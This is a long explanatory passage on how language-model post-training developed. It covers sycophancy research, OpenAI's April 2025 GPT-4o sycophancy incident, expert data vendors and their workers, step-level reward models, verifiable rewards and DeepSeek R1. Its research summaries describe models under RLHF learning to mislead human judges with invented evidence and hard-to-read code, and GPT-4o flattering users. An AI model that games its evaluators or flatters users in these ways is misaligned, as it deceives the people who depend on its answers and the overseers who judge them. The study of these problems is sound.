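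This was a severe test, because each persuasive reply was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The workers couldn't look anything up, and the mistaken belief wasn't their own. When they chose the persuasive reply, it was probably more because they couldn't work out which reply was true than because they preferred flattery.

Using the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, some kinds of sycophancy became less common.

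Sharma and colleagues also tried a simple way to improve the reward model. They began every conversation it scored with an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The reward model then favoured sycophantic replies less, but it remained well short of a perfect judge. For the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge choosing among 4,096 replies would have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because sometimes no truthful reply was available. The unmodified reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time.

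### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's problem arose when it gave more weight to ratings from users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

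OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A shorter OpenAI post from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

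User ratings plausibly reward agreement more strongly than paid raters' judgments do, because a user may be rating praise of their own business plan, while a paid rater judges an answer to someone else's question. But the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data, and the company published no measurements separating the effects of these changes.

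Before OpenAI released the update, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI went with the users' response over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded.

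By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let bad behaviour block a release even when user trials go well. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better target, since people may come to regret advice they enjoyed at first. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a user who never discovers a mistake will stay satisfied.

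### How much sycophancy comes from preferences

Many researchers had assumed that preference training was the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They used three tests, in which higher scores mean more sycophancy. The averages across the three models are:

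| Test | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

In every case, a model was at least 92% as sycophantic after SFT as it was after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after SFT came in OLMo 3's final training stage, which used answers that a computer could check. The model's rate of siding with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

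For models like these, skipping preference training would evidently not prevent sycophancy. The results are less informative about where the habit came from, because developers often use demonstrations written by other models. If those models were trained on human approval, SFT could pass the habit on. The three models were trained with DPO or a similar method, so the study doesn't test reinforcement learning against a reward model, or against user ratings like those used in the GPT-4o update.

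*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the comparisons in three public datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This fits the modest effect Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's data. They also noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Human comparisons seem to add some pressure to agree, which varies with the subject and the raters. But they are not the only source, so cleaning up the comparisons alone would leave much of the problem in place.

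### Wrong answers that look right

Developers can test for flattery once they know to look for it, but a model that has become better at making wrong answers convincing is harder to detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training can unintentionally have this effect.

The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so the judges could only skim them. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could write their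 own tests and run the code.

The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on demonstrations, then trained them with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their judges, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

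The judges then assessed 250 questions for each task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after RLHF:

| Task and reward | Judges' overall error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
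| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The judges' approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after RLHF, but the answers were barely more accurate. With the first reward model, the judges did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes before and after, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests.

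After RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented evidence that judges found more believable. One judge was persuaded by made-up statistics. The wrong programs had fewer named parts and more tangled logic. This made them harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. An earlier program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

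The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model in this study.

The fault lay mainly with the reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead of approval, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled the judges far less often. This partly answers the objection that the models were too small to improve and could earn more reward only by sounding convincing.

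The setup still favoured persuasion in some ways. For the reading task, the researchers list only the question and answer options as training inputs, not the passage. If the list is complete, the model was arguing about a text it hadn't seen, although some of its arguments apparently quoted real fragments of it. The reward for the programming task wasn't fitted to human ratings, though it matched the judges' verdicts nearly as well as the judges matched one another. Larger models, or judges with more time, might give different results. The study shows that RLHF can make mistakes harder to find, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

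### What better judges would need

Majority votes can reduce the effect of careless choices, and Sharma and colleagues suggest them as one way to improve a reward model. But if most raters believe a confidently stated falsehood, a majority vote will produce the wrong label more often than a single rater would.

Wen and colleagues' experiment with true correctness suggests a different remedy, rewarding answers for being right. This takes a lot of human work. In the reading task, the correct answers came from three to five people with no time limit. Each programming problem had about 34 tests on average, which people also designed without time pressure. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such answers or tests.

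Developers therefore wanted judges who could check the substance of an answer. They could hire subject experts, use automatic checks where possible, or give ordinary raters tools that point out errors. But knowledge alone may not be enough. The students who judged the programs were experienced Python programmers who could run the code, yet they still approved almost half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF. An expert who quickly compares two finished answers may make the same kind of mistake. It can be more useful to pay that expert to prepare the check in advance, for example by writing a correct solution or a thorough set of tests.

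## 2023–2026: Domain experts take over the writing

Giving ordinary raters more time doesn't make up for missing knowledge. The crowd workers who overlooked errors in confident answers had spent less than three minutes on each pair. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues had specialists write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the field, or studying for one, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

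The best system based on GPT-4 scored 39%, so even in 2023 a clever non-specialist with a search engine would have struggled to correct the model on these questions. Newer models have since outscored the specialists.

GPQA's question writers made the questions hard to look up, so the gap between specialists and non-specialists is probably wider than it would be for most things people ask a chatbot. Participants also had to answer the questions, whereas raters usually compare answers. But comparing is not much easier when a question has one short correct answer, and a rater who can't tell which answer is right can judge only by length, tone and layout. Hiring one specialist doesn't guarantee a correct judgment either, since the specialists got about a third of the answers wrong at first.

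### What the experts write

Developers responded by hiring people trained in the subject to write material as well as judge it, and still had them compare answers. On Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, cardiologists invent complex heart cases, review model-written reports and rank the model's answers. This description comes from an essay by Yale researcher Julián Posada, which Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises.

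Experts contribute most directly by writing full solutions, with every step included. If reviewers accept a solution as correct, it becomes a *golden answer*, which the developer can use as a demonstration or as a standard for marking other answers. In programming, an expert may instead repair code the model wrote, which shows where the model went wrong. A *reasoning trace* records how the expert reached an answer, including ideas they tried and dropped. According to The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025), OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models that reason at length before answering, showed how far a model could get with many mathematics and coding problems and only a few examples of human reasoning. Experts also write grading criteria and tasks for simulated software.

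Developers often ask experts for problems that the current model fails, because it has little to learn from those it already solves. This makes errors in the experts' own answers a bigger problem. Suppose the model answers 90% of an expert's questions correctly, and 5% of the expert's answers are wrong, independently of the model's. If two wrong answers never match, the model and the expert disagree on 14.5% of the questions. A developer who keeps only those questions raises the error rate in the expert's answers from 5% to 34%, and needs a second expert to find the wrong ones.

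### One task from prompt to training example

OpenAI asked scores of biology PhDs to summarize laboratory methods, available before August 2024, for measuring the effects of many genetic variants at once on gene expression, the process by which a cell uses a gene. Palazzolo's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* gives this as an example of how OpenAI was improving its reasoning models.

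In an invented example from the same field, a geneticist is asked to write a realistic question that the client's model gets wrong in at least three of four attempts. She describes a laboratory that wants to know which of its 2,000 small DNA variants change how strongly a gene is switched on. The model answers well all four times. She then adds that the experiment uses human neurons. This time, in three of four attempts, the model recommends carrying the DNA into the cells on plasmids, small rings of DNA that neurons don't readily take up.

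Next she writes her own answer, recommending that the laboratory use a virus to deliver the DNA and tag each variant with a short barcode sequence. The laboratory should then compare how often each barcode appears in the cells' RNA and in their DNA, since a high RNA-to-DNA ratio means strong expression. In the reasoning trace, she notes that she first considered plasmids and explains why she rejected them.

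A second geneticist answers the question before seeing her answer. He picks the same method, but points out that it tests each variant outside its natural place in the genome, so the laboratory should confirm the most interesting results by editing those variants into the cells' own DNA. She adds this to her answer. Software then checks the format and looks for signs that a chatbot wrote the text. Companies automate much of this checking. The chief executive of Snorkel AI, a data supplier, told Reuters that the company's experts design the tasks while AI does much of the quality control (*Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*, 2026).

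The developer can now fine-tune the model on the question, the trace and the answer. The model already gave most of those words a high probability, so it learns mainly from the few that it didn't, such as "virus" where the answer names the delivery method. The developer could also use the answer and a failed attempt as a preference comparison, or keep the question out of training and test the model on it.

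It is hard to predict what the model will learn from this. It might learn a fact about neurons, or a more useful habit of checking whether a method suits the cells. The one correct attempt suggests that the model already had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it reliably. If it had failed every time because it lacked the knowledge, the example might have taught it to guess, as Gudibande and colleagues warned.

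### Marks for every step

An expert can also show where a solution goes wrong without writing a new one. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had raters check a GPT-4-based model's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The raters marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral and usually stopped at the first mistake. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. After filtering, the dataset contained about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the labeling was open only to raters who had agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

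In an early phase, raters could write the next step themselves if all the model's suggestions were wrong. This was slow, and solutions often got stuck in long series of reasonable steps that came no closer to an answer. The researchers then switched to complete solutions, mostly choosing ones that their current reward model had scored highly despite a wrong final answer. In a smaller simulation, this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

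The finished reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with nine steps at 98% and one at 30% scores 0.25. Ten steps at 95% score 0.60, so the solution with no obvious weak point ranks higher. Longer solutions also tend to score lower, because each added step multiplies the score by a number below one. Twenty steps at 95% score only 0.36.

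The researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and let the reward model pick one. Its choice had the correct final answer on 78.2% of the problems. They also trained an outcome reward model, which learned only whether each solution's final answer was right. They compared the two on recent exam questions, which came out too late to be in GPT-4's pretraining data, with 100 solutions to choose from each time:

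| Exam | Reward model trained on step labels | Reward model trained on final answers | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12, mathematics contests | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All 234 questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The overall gain of nine percentage points is large, but it may not come entirely from the step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, picked at random. Its training data also counted a solution as correct if bad reasoning reached the right answer. To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, which the large step-trained model labeled in place of human raters. The models trained on step labels did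 better at every amount of data. This is better evidence for the method, though it relies on labels from a model.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found that step labels and final answers led to similar accuracy in school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think that study used too few step labels to show the advantage of step labels. In their own study, they used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions, so they didn't test whether a policy trained against it would learn to write steps that look correct but aren't.

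Step labels are also expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes having a model mark each step and then judge the whole solution. Training rewards only the final judgement, but the model also gets better at marking steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions labels that researchers construct automatically or get from formal verification tools. It also notes that the method is harder to apply to agents, because it may not be clear until the outcome is known whether a single action was right.

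### What imitation leaves out

Demonstrations are good for teaching a format, a professional convention or a procedure that the model would rarely try by itself. They work less well for long tasks. If a model completes each step correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will finish about 90% of 10-step tasks without a mistake, but only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of 100-step tasks.

One mistake often leads to another. An expert's demonstration shows what to do after a correct step, so a model that imitates it gets little practice at continuing from a wrong one. In the extreme case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. If the chance of making that first mistake is 1% at each step, the model makes an average of 11 wrong steps in a 50-step task and 37 in a 100-step task, so doubling the length more than triples the number of wrong steps. If the model always recovered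 immediately, the averages would be 0.5 and 1.

Experts tend to leave their mistakes and corrections out of their demonstrations. A programmer usually deletes the version that crashed before handing in working code, and an accountant's finished spreadsheet doesn't show the wrong cell she fixed. Yet the ability to recover from mistakes helps a model a great deal. If the model in the example corrected nine in ten of its mistakes, it would finish about 90% of 100-step tasks with no errors left.

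Reasoning traces that include false starts help with this, as does corrected code if the developer also keeps the faulty version. But experts make different mistakes from models, so it's more useful to have them correct the model's own attempts. The experts have to keep doing this as the model changes, for much the same reason Christiano and colleagues needed new comparisons throughout training.

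Imitation also tends to stop at the demonstrator's level. The SFT loss is lowest when the policy gives each response the same probability a demonstrator would, mistakes included. If 65% of the experts who answer a question get it right, a perfect imitator also gets it right 65% of the time. A developer can get past this limit by generating many answers and taking the most common one, which will nearly always be right if the experts' mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. A model can also get past it by combining the knowledge of different specialists. Neither method helps when most experts make the same mistake.

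Training can go further than imitation if a person or a program can judge the results. Lightman and colleagues' reward model regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that GPT-4 solved in only a few percent of its attempts. GPT-4 could already produce those solutions, but training it to imitate its typical output would not have made them more common.

### Do experts make better judges?

A chemist should judge chemistry answers better than a layperson, and GPQA supports this for questions with definite answers. But there is little public evidence about how much a chemist's judgement improves a model trained on it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released one of the more useful datasets in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with 40,476 comparisons that the chipmaker Nvidia had bought. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience for code, and fluency for languages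 other than English. The requirements for the general set were lower.

Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgements that were closest together. They also trained reward models on single sets. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses:

| Training set | Comparisons | RM-Bench, code | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench, coding | JudgeBench, overall |
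|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 59.5% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 68.5% | 78.4% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 65.5% | 73.5% | 54.8% | 72.0% |
| Other languages | 8,063 | 66.8% | 82.4% | 59.5% | 69.4% |

The science set supports hiring specialists, because it matched the general set overall with about a quarter as many comparisons. Both sets used prompts from the same collection and raters from Scale AI, but their topics differed, so the prompts may explain the result as well as the raters do.

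The code set indicates that a rater's expertise doesn't help much if the instructions lead the reward model to learn something other than correctness. Experienced software engineers made the comparisons, yet the reward model trained on them was worse at judging code than the one trained on science. On RM-Bench, it scored 94.0% when the better response was also longer or more elaborately formatted, but only 52.2%, close to chance, when the worse response was. Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions were partly responsible, because they told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the coding tests count only correctness.

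The researchers also used the reward model trained on the combined general, science and code sets to train a policy. The policy's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 80.7 using an older Nvidia reward model. The larger gain may partly reflect the amount and type of data, since HelpSteer3 was more than four times as large as Nvidia's previous set of comparisons and covered harder prompts. The reward model trained on other languages had the best RM-Bench score but raised the policy's score only to 69.8, so a reward model's test scores are an uncertain guide to its usefulness in training.

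A proper test of expert data would have experts and ordinary raters judge the same pairs, then train a reward model on each group's choices and a policy against each reward model. Wang and colleagues didn't do this. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists despite having the strongest models. This shows that these companies believe expert data is useful, and they may well have private results to support that belief, but outsiders can't check them.

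The Verge reports that models trained on expert ratings often just sound more expert. They pass bar exams but invent case law, or pass accounting exams but choose the wrong cells in a spreadsheet.

### The companies that supply experts

In early 2024, Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers to help teach chatbots to code. Brendan Foody and two school friends had founded the start-up the year before to recruit programmers overseas. According to The Verge, some of the engineers complained about missing pay, and Foody decided to sell to AI companies directly. Scale had built its business on hundreds of thousands of people who labelled images for self-driving cars and later rated chatbot answers, but it now had to find people with experience in particular professions.

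Surge AI had grown more quietly by recruiting more selectively and paying around $30 an hour. It reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. Scale had told investors to expect more than $1 billion that year but took in about $870 million, according to documents that Weinberg and Huang describe in *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale*. Handshake, a careers network for students and graduates, entered the business in early 2025. Its advantage was that its network already included 20 million alumni.

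In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Rival developers worried that Scale was no longer neutral, and many took their business elsewhere. Handshake says demand for its experts tripled overnight. By September, Scale's interim chief executive was saying the company still worked with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

Nobody publishes reliable figures for total spending. Investors and people in the industry gave The Verge rough estimates of more than $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. Software engineering was the largest field, followed by finance and consulting. The buyers also kept ordering older kinds of data. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge, which sells all the different kinds, described them as almost complementary.

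Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (2026). About 91% came from developers of AI models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Dependence on a few customers has badly hurt data companies before. Appen, an Australian company that once got 80% of its revenue from five clients, had lost 97% of its market value by late 2025. Mercor expects businesses other than AI developers to provide most of its revenue by 2028, and it plans to open an Asian office and seek Chinese AI developers as clients, as Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

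In November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) claims that the company has more than five million experts in its network, but far fewer seem to be working at any one time. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (Kelley, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. At the $95 an hour that Foody gave as Mercor's average rate in 2025, that is less than an hour and a half of work, so most of these contractors presumably work part-time or irregularly.

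### Pay and working conditions

Recruiters advertise very different rates for this work:

| Work | Advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Lawyers | $400 |
| Dermatologists, on Mercor | Up to $250 |
| Doctors in the United States, on Outlier | Up to $180 |
| Poets, on Mercor | Up to $150 |
| Video editors, on Mercor | Up to $45 |
| Swahili work in Tanzania, on Outlier | Up to $12.50 |
| Tagalog work in the Philippines, on Outlier | Up to $7.50 |

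The rate for lawyers comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), the Mercor rates from the Wall Street Journal's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and the Outlier rates from Infobae. Most of these rates are upper limits, and none shows how many hours of work a person will get.

Rates can also fall between projects. Mercor contractors told Business Insider that one project paid $16 an hour, though some of them had earned up to $60 on earlier ones. According to reporting by Josh Dzieza that Posada cites, a designer earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta until the project ended, and the same work reappeared a few days later under another name at $16. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among their problems.

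Many contractors work under time limits. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one communications specialist said that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that she lost the pay for any task that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time. Tight limits are bad for the workers and probably for the data too, since a specialist in a hurry has less chance to use the knowledge she was hired for. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some doing so.

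The companies generally treat these workers as independent contractors, a status that several lawsuits dispute. Scale and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, but denied breaking the law. A judge had given preliminary approval but had not issued a final ruling by 17 November 2026, Infobae reports. A Texas suit alleges that Mercor sets contractors' rates, controls their hours, monitors their screens and deducts time before paying them. Another suit claims that a recruiter misclassified thousands of college students and others (Morse, 2026, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*).

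Mercor also faced at least seven proposed or filed class actions after a data breach in spring 2026. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers, as PYMNTS reports in *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). They also allege that Mercor used recorded interviews to train AI models, and that some material in its clients' training data may have belonged to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach and had not resumed it by July.

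## 2024–2025: Automatic checks for mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train a model without asking anyone to judge its answers. They instead use a *verifiable reward*, which is computed by an automatic check. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

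The training loop is the same as in RLHF, except that an automatic check replaces the reward model. The policy writes several answers to a problem, the program checks each one, and the algorithm makes passing answers more likely and failing answers less likely. A confident tone doesn't earn a reward by itself, and the policy doesn't have to reason as an expert would, because the program checks only the result.

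### Scoring answers against each other

The Chinese company DeepSeek replaced PPO's value function, the network that predicts a response's score, with a simpler comparison called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's advantage is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

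Suppose that two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Rare results count for more:

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
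| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | No signal | No signal |

If every answer in a group passes or every answer fails, each reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that group. With groups of 16, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in about 85% of groups, and a model that solves it 99% of the time will pass all 16 equally often. At 50%, almost every group contains both passes and failures. Developers therefore pay for problems that a model solves only some of the time, and they need harder ones as the model improves. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on problems of medium difficulty gave all three models their best average score on five mathematics benchmarks when the number of sampled answers was held equal.

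Dropping the value function saves a lot of memory, because it is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that it is hard to predict the final score from half of a long solution, since the model may later retract what it has written. In a test on MATH problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage seems to be convenience.

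### o1 and an open recipe

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes two curves from the announcement. One shows accuracy rising with the computing used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising with the computing used to answer each problem. Both are roughly log-linear, so each doubling of computing raises accuracy by about the same number of points. By contrast, the quality of policies trained against reward models had peaked and then fallen as optimisation continued.

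Two months later, *Tulu 3* (2024) named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and published a full recipe with the data and code. The developers fine-tuned a model on demonstrations, then trained it on preferences between its own answers and those of other models, and finally with automatic checks. By Lambert's rough count, the recipe used about a million demonstrations, a million comparisons and 10,000 problems with checks. The finished models did better than other open models of the same size, but this result doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

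### Reasoning without demonstrations

DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without any demonstrations. The researchers suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check their work. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer. They gave it one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections.

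R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

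The solutions also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one passage, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment", the model stops and starts a problem again. "Wait" became much more frequent after about step 8,000. The researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, so some of the later increase may reflect the extra room. Accuracy also jumped at step 8,200.

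R1-Zero's post-training used no demonstrations, but its base model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers removed about six million mathematics texts that might overlap with test questions, but their filter couldn't catch paraphrases.

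At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, training R1-Zero cost about $202,000. The later work on R1 brought the total to $294,000. These figures leave out the cost of the base model. Many of the questions came from exams and contests that people had already written.

### What DeepSeek put back

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read. The model mixed English and Chinese within a single solution, often gave only the final answer as its summary, and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages, starting again from the base model.

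DeepSeek first collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. These edited solutions became demonstrations for the first stage of training. The second stage was reinforcement learning with automatic checks and a small reward for staying in one language. In the third stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were for reasoning, mostly the model's own correct solutions, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. The last stage combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

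| Test | R1-Zero | After edited demonstrations | After automatic checks | After broader fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval, following format instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Arena Hard, difficult user prompts | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics contest | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
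| GPQA Diamond, expert science questions | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating, programming contests | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

The edited demonstrations taught R1 to follow instructions, and a few thousand of them were enough to raise the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. The final R1 roughly matched o1, for which OpenAI had reported 79.2% on AIME. But R1-Zero did better than the final R1 on the Chinese contest and the science questions, so making the model more readable and helpful may have reduced some of its abilities.

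The last stage mainly improved results on tests of instruction-following and user preference, and it raised the Arena Hard score by about 17 points. This gain calls for some caution because R1 was trained for something close to the test. To make the comparisons for its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge pairs of answers with Arena Hard's own grading prompt. DeepSeek had therefore brought back preference training, but with AI feedback instead of human raters for helpfulness.

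Using a reward model for helpfulness also brought back the weakness of reward models. When training against it went on too long, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The edited demonstrations also used "I" more often because users find this more engaging, though the researchers admit that this style may make people trust the model more than they should.

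### New ability or better odds

R1-Zero's improvement on AIME could mean that it learned to solve new kinds of problem, or that it now regularly finds solutions that the base model found occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

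Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% and never solves B. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A. This can happen because most groups of answers to B contain no success, so training mainly reinforces whatever works on A.

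Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version. In one training run, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

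Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The results were similar for programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. A base model also assigned high probability to solutions from its trained version, although this check used only two problems.

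They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. It solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. Demonstrations from a stronger model can evidently add something that the automatic checks did not add in these experiments. A developer with one of the best models may have no stronger model to copy, which is a reason to keep buying demonstrations from experts.

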